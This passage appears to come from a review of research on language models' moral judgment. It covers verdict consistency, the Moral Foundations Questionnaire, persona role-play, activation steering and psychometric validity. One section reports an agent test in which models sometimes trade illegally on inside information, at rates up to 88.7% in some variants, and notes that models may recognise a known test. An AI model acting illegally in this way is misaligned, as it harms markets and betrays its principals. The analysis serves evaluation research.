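The flip rate may have fallen even if order had as much influence as before. The temperature was 0.7, so some of the original 14.3% could be due to sampling randomness, and a model that becomes more decisive will flip less often by chance.

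The framing figures in the table need more caution than the others because the models scored their own answers. As a check, a larger Gemma 4 model that had taken no part in the training scored the same answers from before and after training. It also found a rise, from 54.3% to 58.6%. On the original model's answers, the smaller judge flagged only 5.2%, and the larger one flagged 97.2% of those same answers, so the two differed mainly in how readily they flagged an answer. Their kappa was only 0.084, but with such different flagging rates it could not have exceeded about 0.09. The rise is therefore fairly credible, but the true level could be anywhere from rare to more than half. Both judges belong to the same model family, and nobody compared their scores with human ones.

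The worked examples show that order flips can easily fall without any improvement in judgment. Even four random examples reduced flips more than training did, but the model came to accept the user's framing in 81.4% of answers, by its own scoring. The chosen examples lowered sycophancy, but with them the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 without examples.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on whatever premises the user supplies, but they did not test this explanation. They also trained only one small model, though two further runs with a changed training method or different dilemmas also produced steadier verdicts without better judgment.

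### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning before answering might also improve consistency and judgment. It raised agreement across formats by less than three points in the closely matched models tested on Reddit dilemmas, and it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias toward "no". In May 2026, Madur ran the ten-pair paraphrase test described earlier both in an instant mode, with little or no reasoning, and in a thinking mode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matching pairs in instant mode to nine in thinking mode, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 scored the same in both.

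These scores of 0.90 to 1.00 leave a lot of room for error. The exact 95% intervals are:

| Matching pairs | Observed agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.997 |

A model that gives matching verdicts on 75% of such pairs in the long run still has a 24% chance of matching on at least nine of ten. Pooling the models' results doesn't help much, because they all judged the same ten pairs. Ten pairs are therefore too few to establish Madur's conclusion that these models are substantially more robust to paraphrase than earlier research would have predicted, or to show whether reasoning makes verdicts steadier.

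Reasoning changed some verdicts. Madur took the majority of three answers to each of 100 scenarios, with and without reasoning. The two verdicts differed on 1% of scenarios for both Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Repeated answers in the same mode varied so rarely that chance alone would probably produce differences on no more than about 5% of scenarios. The changes for DeepSeek and Qwen are probably real, but without an answer key we can't tell whether they were improvements.

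Madur did find that the models agreed more after reasoning on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed in instant mode. On average, 6.7 of the ten possible pairs of models matched, up from 5.4. Some of that increase would have occurred without reasoning, because Madur chose scenarios where agreement had been unusually low the first time. Models trained on similar text can also converge on the same mistake. The average amount of reasoning per answer ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

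### No violations in 27,000 trials

The difficulty of interpreting a perfect score is clearest in Libert and colleagues' insider-trading test. They adapted a scenario from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which an AI agent has a chance to trade illegally on inside information. They changed details that should not matter, such as the company's name, the names of the agent's tools and the wording of the messages, and ran each version 300 times.

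| Model | Gap between highest and lowest violation rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 71.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.7 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.7 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B | 0 points |

Llama never made the illegal trade under some company names, but made it in 88.7% of runs in the worst version. Sampling randomness can't explain such gaps. The published totals imply about 30 versions per model, and if the changes between versions had no effect, the highest and lowest of 30 such rates would typically differ by at most about 12 points.

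The three models in the last row committed no violations in 9,000 trials each. They may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or training may have taught them to recognize this published scenario and refuse, which might not carry over to other cases. Libert and colleagues point out that their data fit both explanations, because every version kept the recognizable structure of the original. Testing a version in which the information was already public, so that the trade was legal, would help distinguish them. If a model still refused, its perfect record would look more like a fixed reaction to the scenario.

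This uncertainty was one reason Libert and colleagues wrote new scenarios for their main study. In these scenarios, at a single level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting differed by up to 99 points between paraphrases, and GPT-5.4's by up to 97. These results make it hard to assume that the stable refusals of earlier models from the same companies reflect a general ability. But the new dilemmas deliberately had two defensible answers, whereas insider trading is illegal, and wording matters more when a model is nearly undecided. The 99- and 97-point gaps were also the largest of 15 for each model, so typical gaps were smaller.

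### Testing for competence

Haas and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that good answers are not enough, partly because a model may achieve even a perfect record by recognizing standard dilemmas and commentary on them from its training. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, they distinguish moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

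One proposal is to test models on unfamiliar questions designed to prevent guessing, and to ask each question in several wordings and formats. Each question should also include details that can be changed, some relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable as part of planning a surprise party, so a competent model should take the party into account. Its judgment should stay the same if the lie happens on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

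Haas and colleagues argue that the reasons behind a model's advice matter even to someone who only wants good advice, because competence is probably the best evidence that the model will keep performing well at scale. A model that disapproves of lying because it has memorized familiar examples may fail on an unfamiliar one. Their tests measure only answers, though, so they can't rule out that a model responds to the right details for the wrong reasons. Which details are relevant also depends on moral views that differ between cultures. Haas and colleagues recognize that clever test design cannot solve this problem, and suggest that culturally specific tests may be necessary.

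### Why consistency still matters

A verdict that changes with irrelevant wording cannot be tracking the moral facts, because those haven't changed. Philosophers have used this argument against human moral judgment too, mostly with evidence from studies that showed each wording to a different group of people. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) gave the same people more than one wording and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

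A simple calculation shows how much consistency matters for accuracy. Suppose there are two possible verdicts on every item, exactly one of them is right, and a model judges each item in two equivalent forms. Every flip then produces one right answer and one wrong one. If the flip rate is $f$, the accuracy $a$ over both forms must satisfy

$$\frac{f}{2} \le a \le 1 - \frac{f}{2}$$

A model with a flip rate of 20% can have an accuracy anywhere from 10% to 90%. With a flip rate of zero, the range is 0% to 100%. Greater consistency therefore makes both higher and lower accuracy possible.

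Models often give consistent wrong answers to questions that have an answer key. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), a study of questions from professional finance exams, 60% of wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.80. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

Consistency can still be useful evidence if right answers are more consistent than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and that 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones are consistent. A consistent answer then has an 86% chance of being right, and an inconsistent one has a 33% chance. In this example, learning that an answer is inconsistent changes its estimated chance of being right much more than learning that it is consistent.

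Inconsistency doesn't always mean that a model is ignoring the facts, however. Suppose two models judge Dana in two wordings and for two different reasons for cancelling, and blame her at these rates:

| Model | Wording | Concert | Daughter in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Formal | 90% | 30% |
| First | Casual | 70% | 10% |
| Second | Formal | 90% | 90% |
| Second | Casual | 10% | 10% |

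The second model responds only to the wording. The first model's rate shifts by 20 points with the wording, but by 60 with her reason for cancelling, whichever wording is used. The first model therefore responds to the facts, though imperfectly, and averaging its answers over wordings would give a reasonable picture of how it judges. Libert and colleagues leave open which kind of model they tested. Their models might have a settled policy that the wording obscures, in which case training them to ignore irrelevant variation could help, or they might have no underlying policy to recover.

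They also warn against using their scores as a training reward. Holding one firm preference may be the easiest way to raise stability, monotonicity and decisiveness, so training on the scores could push models toward rigid rules with a few explicit exceptions.

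## What the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures in people and in models

Moral foundations theory tries to explain why people disagree about right and wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues proposed that moral judgment draws on several kinds of intuition, or *foundations*, which people and cultures weigh differently. The original version has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (which some papers call sanctity). One person might blame Dana for leaving her brother to struggle on his own, which is a concern about care. Another might blame her for putting friends before family, which is a concern about loyalty.

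The theory treats care and fairness as *individualizing* foundations, which protect individuals, and the other three as *binding* foundations, which hold groups together. In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Nosek found that American liberals gave the most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weighted all five more equally. A rival account, the theory of dyadic morality, traces all moral judgments to perceived harm.

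The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has two parts with 15 scored items each. In the first, people rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone suffered emotionally (the care foundation) are when they decide whether something is wrong. In the second, they rate how far they agree with statements, such as one about being proud of their country's history (the loyalty foundation). Ratings run from 0 to 5, and a foundation's score is the average of its six items, three from each part. Some researchers number the ratings 1 to 6 and add them up, which gives scores from 6 to 36. Two further items, including one on whether being good at math is morally relevant, only check whether people are paying attention.

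Several items assume a human respondent. A language model has no country, for example, so it is unclear what its answer to the item about national pride describes.

### The evidence from people

In *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011), Graham, Nosek and colleagues tested the MFQ on more than 34,000 visitors to a research website. To check whether the items for each foundation belong together, they used *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of internal consistency. For $k$ items,

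$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If people who give one item a high rating also tend to give the others high ratings, the totals vary more than the separate items would suggest, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, alpha is 0. The MFQ's alphas ranged from 0.65 for fairness to 0.84 for purity. With six items, these values correspond to average correlations between items of about 0.24 and 0.47, so the items for fairness are only loosely related.

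The scores were fairly stable over time. When 123 students took the MFQ again after about five weeks, their first and second scores correlated at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the foundation. A five-factor model fitted the answers better than models with fewer factors.

A Norwegian sample of 1,282 people shows how the foundations relate to each other. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, used it as a human reference:

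| Foundation | Mean (6 to 36) | Alpha | Correlation with care | With fairness | With loyalty | With authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.7 | 0.62 | | | | |
| Fairness | 27.0 | 0.64 | 0.61 | | | |
| Loyalty | 21.6 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.30 | | |
| Authority | 22.0 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.67 | |
| Purity | 20.0 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The individualizing and binding groups are easy to see, but the evidence for five separate concerns is weaker. Random error in two scores lowers the correlation between them, and a standard correction divides that correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. Using alpha as the reliability, the corrected correlation is $0.67/\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.68}$, or about 0.96, for loyalty and authority, and 0.97 for care and fairness. Alpha can underestimate reliability, which would make these figures too high,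 but in this sample the MFQ hardly distinguishes loyalty from authority or care from fairness.

Even the two groups may not be universal. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites Atari and colleagues (2023), who found that the relations between foundations varied considerably between societies. The division into two groups may partly reflect the Western, educated populations in which psychologists first tested the MFQ.

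Atari and colleagues developed a new version, the MFQ-2, using data from 25 populations. It has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Equality and proportionality replace fairness, because someone may want rewards to match contributions without wanting everyone to receive the same. Respondents rate on a five-point scale how well each statement describes them.

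Papers on language models don't always use these names in the same way. Yu and colleagues report MFQ-2 results for the five original foundations, with a single score for fairness. Andersen and Dichas use "MFQ2" for the second part of the older questionnaire.

### Why the statistics need different respondents

Alpha depends on differences between respondents. Suppose four people and four runs of one model each rate two care items:

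| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Person B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Person C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Person D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model, run 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Model, run 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Model, run 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Model, run 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

For the people, the item variances are 3.33 and 3.00 and the variance of the totals is 12.33, so alpha is 0.97. For the runs, the item variances are 0.33 each and the variance of the totals is 0.67, so alpha is 0. When a researcher asks each item in a new conversation, a chance high rating on one item has no influence on the next, so the ratings vary independently. An alpha of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the model's answers are incoherent. If the model gave the same ratings every time, all the variances would be 0 and alpha would be undefined.

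A hundred runs of one model are therefore repeated measurements of a single respondent. They make the estimate of its scores ten times as precise as one run would, but they don't show whether respondents who care more about loyalty also care more about authority. Andersen and Dichas tried to get around this by drawing many simulated sets of answers from a model's probabilities for each item. The correlations between items fell to almost zero, as expected mathematically.

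Asking a model all the items in one conversation creates relationships between its answers, but perhaps only because the model can see its earlier answers and continues the pattern. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) fixed a model's answer to the first item of a personality test and then asked the other 59 in the same conversation. Llama 2's answers fell into two clusters, although the test is supposed to measure five traits.

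*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations between many items. In its usual form,

$$x_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij} f_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the answer to item $i$, $f_j$ is the respondent's level of trait $j$, $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the answer, and the *loading* $\lambda_{ij}$ is how strongly the item reflects the trait. If two items reflect only one trait, with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 across respondents. The five-factor structure of the MFQ is a finding about such correlations, so nobody can look for it in the answers of a single respondent.

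*Measurement invariance* means that a test works the same way in different groups. If $w$ is a person's level of a trait and $g$ is the group they belong to, it requires

$$P(x \mid w, g) = P(x \mid w)$$

People with equal levels of the trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they are in. One MFQ purity item asks about God's approval, and a religious person may well rate it higher than an atheist who cares just as much about purity. A difference between the two groups' scores would then partly reflect religion. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing against the use of human tests for AI, also describes metric invariance, a weaker condition that requires only equal loadings. Testing either condition requires a varied sample from each group. Without such a test, we can't assume that a model's loyalty score of 3 means the same as a person's.

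### Who is the respondent?

Researchers have treated language models as respondents in three ways:

| Respondent | Why the answers differ | What a correlation between loyalty and authority means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | Sampling randomness | Usually nothing | There is only one respondent |
| Many models | Differences in training and design | Models that score higher on loyalty also score higher on authority | The models are few and often closely related |
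| One model playing many characters | Different descriptions in the prompt | The model portrays loyal characters as respectful of authority | The scores may describe the model's picture of people |

Repeated runs of one model are enough to describe its average scores. But those scores can be close to human averages even if the model gives every item the same rating. A model that rated every item 4 on the 1-to-6 scale would score 24 on every foundation, within four points of each Norwegian mean. By comparison, the small Gemma 4 model that Andersen and Dichas tested scored more than six points above the human mean on both care and fairness.

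This is why Andersen and Dichas used the attention items. They required a model to pass at least as often as the Norwegian respondents, 92.2% of whom passed. Three of the six models, Gemma 4 and two Qwen models, met this requirement. The other three had scores close to the human means, but their answers barely depended on the items' content. Passing shows that a model can distinguish obviously relevant considerations from irrelevant ones, but it doesn't establish that the loyalty items measure loyalty in that model.

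A set of different models is a more natural population, because differences between models can persist from one occasion to the next. However, models from the same company may share training data and methods, so 50 models provide less independent evidence than 50 unrelated people.

Researchers can make a sample as large as they need by giving a model different characters, or *personas*. When Sühr and colleagues gave three models 100 personas each, none of the models reproduced the five-factor structure that people show on the same personality test. Without personas, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) instead objects that variation created by prompts is not random enough to stand in for differences between individuals.

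A persona can also bring a model's average scores closer to human ones without revealing anything about the model's own concerns. Andersen and Dichas told their models to answer as an adult from a Norwegian survey panel. The squared distance between the models' scores and the Norwegian average, adjusted for how human scores vary, fell by 44% to 77%. They stress that the description contained no information about how Norwegians had answered, but it did mention a "moderate" moral outlook typical of Norway, and that alone could have moved extreme scores toward the middle.

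### One model playing a hundred characters

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) used personas to separate two kinds of variation in MFQ answers. They had each of 15 models play 100 characters and answer all 30 items as each character. They asked the items one at a time and repeated each ten times, making 30,000 requests per model at a temperature of 0.1.

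If $\sigma_{pq}$ is the standard deviation of the repeated ratings of question $q$ by persona $p$, *moral robustness* is

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}||\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}$$

where $|\mathcal{P}|$ and $|\mathcal{Q}|$ are the numbers of personas and questions. If $\mu_{pq}$ is the average rating and $\bar\mu_q$ is its average over personas, *moral susceptibility* is

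$$S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_q \tau_q, \qquad \tau_q^2 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_p(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2$$

Robustness is high when the same character gives the same rating each time, and susceptibility is high when different characters give different ratings. If a priest averages 4.5 on an authority item and a punk singer averages 1.5, $\tau_q$ is 1.5, however much each character's repeated answers vary.

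| Model | Robustness $R$ | Average standard deviation of repeats, in points | Susceptibility $S$, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.218 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.70 |

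Robustness differs by a factor of 33 between the most and least robust models. The difference is real, but it looks dramatic because the calculation divides by a very small number. If one of ten ratings differs from the others by one point, their standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek's average standard deviation would result if almost every set of ten ratings contained one such deviation. Claude's would result if about 3% of the sets did and the rest were unanimous.

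Robustness in this sense measures sampling randomness, and it depends heavily on the temperature. As the temperature approaches 0, the repeats become identical and $R$ becomes infinite. $R$ does not test whether the ratings stay the same when the wording changes.

A steady score is not necessarily believable. Without a persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust model, scored only 2.00 on care, compared with 3.50 to 5.00 for the other 14 models. It is more likely that it gave usable ratings for only a few items without a persona than that it is much less concerned about suffering than the others. Its five scores were all whole or half numbers, which is consistent with averaging only a few ratings.

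Susceptibility varies much less, from 0.66 to 1.04. The Norwegian standard deviations and alphas imply that people's ratings of a single item have a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 points, so the models' characters differed somewhat less than real people do. Part of the gap arises because the human figure includes random error, whereas averaging ten repeats removes most of it from the models' figure. The 100 characters may also be less diverse than a national sample.

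Some of the characters that models played changed their scores greatly. One raised the average purity score across models from 1.95 to 4.40 and authority from 2.55 to 4.58, while another lowered purity to 1.02. A model's purity score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which character, if any, the model was playing. The changes suggest that models can link a description of a person to moral concerns, but not that the models hold those concerns themselves.

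Costa and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on the later stages of training, in which companies shape a model's behavior, and that susceptibility depends mainly on the initial training on text. They base this on the finding that a model's family, such as Claude or Llama, explains 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness but only 54% of the variation in susceptibility, a share that was not statistically significant. But families also differ in their initial training, so the effect of family on robustness could come from either stage. With only 15 models in six families, there is also little evidence for or against an effect of family on susceptibility. Even random family labels would explain about 36% of the variation on average.

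### Whether the foundations go together across models

The simplest question about a group of models is whether their scores correlate as people's do. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested 21 models from six companies, using 116 one-sentence descriptions of violations rather than the MFQ. The models rated how wrong each violation was from 0 to 4. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

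The binding foundations did go together, in that models that judged disloyalty more harshly also tended to judge disobedience and impurity more harshly. But care and fairness, which correlate at 0.61 in the Norwegian sample, had no strong relationship across models. Care was closely related to purity and authority, which correlate with it at only 0.32 and 0.18 in the Norwegian sample. Kirgis suggests this is because all the companies train their models to avoid toxic output, whatever their other values.

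Kirgis takes the results as some support for applying the theory to models. The results support part of the theory, since the binding cluster appears and the individualizing one doesn't. The sample is also small. Even if the 21 models were independent, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. They are not independent, since OpenAI made six of them and most of those six gave similar ratings, and a few groups of similar models can produce or hide a correlation.

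In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from anxiety to religion. The study provides a small amount of evidence about the MFQ, on which 34 models answered every item. A standard procedure for choosing the number of factors kept two instead of five, and the first accounted for 23.5% of the variation in the answers.

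Two factors could correspond to the individualizing and binding groups, but the number alone doesn't show this. The analysis also had only 34 respondents for 32 items, including the two attention items, so it could easily have missed weaker factors. The result doesn't confirm the five-factor structure in models, but it is too imprecise to refute it.

Plisiecki and colleagues' main finding is that, in the mixed set of questionnaires, a single component explained 47.1% of the differences between models' overall scores on the 45 tests, while the next explained 12.0%. A model's position on this first component was related partly to how readily it agreed with statements about inner experience, such as being overwhelmed by emotions, and partly to how socially desirable its answers were. Human ratings of six properties of the items, including these two, explained only 22.1% of the differences in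 how strongly items were related to the component, which leaves much of its meaning unknown.

Such a general tendency could also affect moral questionnaires. If one model readily describes itself as having human concerns and another avoids this, their scores may differ on several foundations at once even if they would judge Dana the same way. Plisiecki and colleagues did not test this for moral verdicts.

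Single answers in their data were also noisy. When three items appeared twice with identical prompts at temperature 1, the model gave the same rating 70.5% of the time. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.55, but averages over 35 repeated items correlated at 0.92. The models' general response tendencies were therefore much more stable than their answers to particular items, so the large shared component is less likely to be just chance.

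Research on the Big Five, the standard five traits in personality psychology, has produced similar results. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. The researchers had first adapted the items to suit language models, so the poor results are not simply due to items that assume a human body or biography.

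These results concern personality, and moral concerns might behave differently. But they show that a questionnaire supported by decades of evidence from people can fail to distinguish models from one another or traits from one another. They also show that testing more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a sample of 244 models is of little use if they barely differ.

### Changing a model from the inside

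The best evidence that models have something like moral foundations comes from experiments that change their internal workings. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces *activations*, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. If models represent loyalty in a particular way, a researcher might be able to strengthen that representation, a technique called *steering*, and see whether the loyalty score rises.

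Yu and colleagues applied it to 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For each foundation they collected about 200 short scenarios that violated it, and compared the activations with those from scenarios that merely broke a social convention. The difference between the two averages gives a direction at each layer:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{foundation}} - \bar h_{\text{convention}}$$

They scaled $v$ to a standard length and added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered the MFQ-2. They tried seven strengths, from −0.2 to 0.2 times the typical size of the activations at that layer. A foundation passed if its score rose almost linearly as the strength increased.

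It did so in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The directions came from scenarios about other people's conduct, while the MFQ-2 asks about the respondent's own concerns, so this result means that some internal feature must affect both. In the 11 models checked, scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points, so the steering did not simply damage the models' general abilities.

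The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it looks because a combination counted as a success if even one layer passed. Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest response among those that passed. They also scored only the foundation they were trying to change, so the result doesn't show that the steering affected only that foundation. A direction that made a model agree more with every statement would raise the score too.

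They also tried a direction running from authority toward care, and measured its effect on answers to a separate questionnaire about personal values. The theory predicts, for instance, that concern for everyone's welfare should rise and attachment to tradition should fall. Scores moved the predicted way in 64 of 84 cases (76%). A general tendency to agree can't easily explain scores that move in opposite directions. But the 84 cases overlap, since some scores combine others, and answers to a question about political views moved the predicted way in only four of 14 models.

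Andersen and Dichas did report all five scores when they steered Gemma 4 between loyalty and betrayal. The last column of this table is calculated from the Norwegian correlations and shows how much higher the other scores would be, on average, for a person whose loyalty score was 5.7 points higher:

| Foundation | Score before steering | Change when steered toward loyalty | Change when steered toward betrayal | Difference expected in people |
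|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | −7.7 | −4.8 | +1.9 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | −7.8 | −5.0 | +1.4 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | +5.7 | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Authority | 22.1 | +8.4 | +3.3 | +3.7 |
| Purity | 24.7 | +5.9 | +1.6 | +4.0 |

Authority rose more than loyalty did, and care and fairness fell sharply. Steering toward betrayal should have lowered loyalty but raised it slightly. In both directions the high scores fell and the low scores rose, so the steering seems to have reduced the differences between foundations instead of changing a single foundation. In the two larger Qwen models, the same steering left all five scores within 0.13 points of each other.

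This was a weak version of the method. Andersen and Dichas derived their direction from one pair of sentences and used the same layer in every model, whereas Yu and colleagues used hundreds of scenarios and searched for the best layer. Ordinary instructions worked much better. When Andersen and Dichas described a character who valued either the individualizing or the binding foundations, the scores of the three attentive models moved strongly in the expected directions.

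Better directions might still not separate all five foundations. Yu and colleagues measured how far apart the foundations were inside each model, using Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart across the 14 models, compared with 0.82 for purity and authority in one Llama model. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14, although the theory groups fairness with care as individualizing foundations. Yu and colleagues conclude from their results as a whole that models represent the foundations as distinct directions, but their measurements support this much better for care and purity than for loyalty and authority.

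Since the MFQ barely separates loyalty from authority in the Norwegian sample either, a model in which both scores moved together would not necessarily differ from people. To test whether it does, researchers could steer the model toward each foundation in turn, each time reporting all six MFQ-2 scores and the scores on an unrelated questionnaire. If steering toward loyalty raised loyalty and authority but did not change care or the unrelated scores, that would be good evidence of a binding concern inside the model. If every score rose, the steering would only have made the model more likely to agree with questionnaire items.

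## Whether questionnaire scores survive rewording and predict behaviour

Anyone using a model's loyalty score needs to know whether the score would stay the same if the items were reworded, and whether models with high scores give more loyal advice. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested both on 17 models, from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides the MFQ, they used two scales of prejudice: the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, with 22 statements about women and men, and the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, with eight items about Black Americans. They asked each item separately, left the temperature at each model's default, and ran everything five times with different random seeds.

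### Rewording, reversed options and punctuation

Jung and colleagues changed the questionnaires in three ways. GPT-5 reworded every item, and two researchers corrected the results. In a second version, the answer options ran in the opposite order, for instance from "strongly agree" down to "strongly disagree". In a third, the prompt ended with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". The consistency score is the share of answers that stayed exactly the same. These are the figures for the MFQ, with averages calculated from the published scores:

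| Change | Average of 17 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reworded | 0.63 | 0.41 (Gemma 3 12B) | 0.85 (Centaur) |
| Options reversed | 0.58 | 0.40 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.72 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Punctuation changed | 0.88 | 0.61 (Gemma 3 1B) | 0.97 (three models) |

The corresponding averages are 0.57, 0.65 and 0.92 for the sexism scale and 0.62, 0.62 and 0.89 for the racism scale. Reversing the options therefore reduced consistency most on the MFQ. The most extreme single result is on the racism scale, where Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers when the punctuation changed and none when the options were reversed. A model that always picked the first option listed would produce this pattern.

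These scores include sampling randomness, but they don't cover repeats of the identical prompt, which would show how often answers change by chance. The punctuation change is a reasonable substitute because it hardly alters the question. On average it changed 12% of MFQ answers, compared with 37% for rewording and 42% for reversal, so chance explains only part of the instability. But the models differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 33% of its answers after the punctuation change and 38% after each of the other two, so most of its apparent sensitivity to wording may be chance. Qwen 2.5 72B changed only 3% after the punctuation change, but 44% after rewording and 53% after reversal.

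Exact agreement on single items is also a poor measure of whether the foundation scores are stable. It counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 0 to 5, and each foundation score is an average of six items. Suppose that 40% of a model's ratings move by one point, up or down with equal probability. Many of these changes cancel, so the foundation score typically changes by $\sqrt{0.4/6}$, or about 0.26 points on the 0-to-5 scale. If the same ratings all moved up, the score would rise by 0.4. Reversing the options could easily cause such a one-way shift, because a model that tends to choose the first option will give low ratings in one order and high ratings in the other. Averaging the two orders would remove much of that bias.

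### How people compare

Some rewordings change what an item means. "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became "For a good society, justice is essential", and someone who puts compassion first could reject the original and accept the new version. To allow for this, Jung and colleagues gave both versions to 150 people in the United States, with quotas for age and education, and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks. They then asked whether each model's consistency was unusually low or high compared with these people's. The lower limit was

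$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of people fall. This is a common rule for spotting outliers, and it is lenient as a test of equivalence. If the middle half of people had kept between 50% and 70% of their answers, a model would have had to keep fewer than 20% to count as unusual.

Jung and colleagues describe the models' reliability under rewording as acceptable and their overall reliability as moderate. The human baseline is only weak support for the first judgment, because the limit was lenient and people answered both versions in one session, where remembering their earlier answers may have made them more consistent. The baseline does not cover reversed options, for which Jung and colleagues rely on earlier research that found the order of a rating scale had little or no effect on people. By that standard, an average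 of 0.58 on the MFQ is poor. Even a model that ignored the items and chose at random between two neighboring ratings would score 0.50.

### Correlations between the scales

Jung and colleagues then tested validity, first by checking whether scores on different scales were related as they are in people (*convergent validity*). They expected models with higher sexism scores to have higher racism scores, and models with higher authority scores to score higher on benevolent sexism, which idealizes women as pure and in need of protection. They expected fairness scores to correlate weakly and negatively with hostile sexism scores.

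All three correlations had the expected sign. The two positive ones were moderate (one was 0.43), and the correlation between fairness and hostile sexism was −0.37. With 17 models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.76 for the correlation of 0.43, and from about −0.72 to 0.13 for the correlation of −0.37. If the scales were unrelated and the three results independent, all three correlations would still have the expected sign one time in eight.

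Some of the agreement also comes from the wording of the items. One of the six authority items is "Men and women each have different roles to play in society", which could almost belong to the sexism scale. More generally, *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text alone* (Hommel and Arslan, 2025) reports that the text of a questionnaire contains a good deal of information about which answers go together. A model could reproduce the human pattern without acting on the attitudes in question, either because it has learned how such statements are related or because its training makes it reject every statement that sounds offensive.

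### Advice on matching dilemmas

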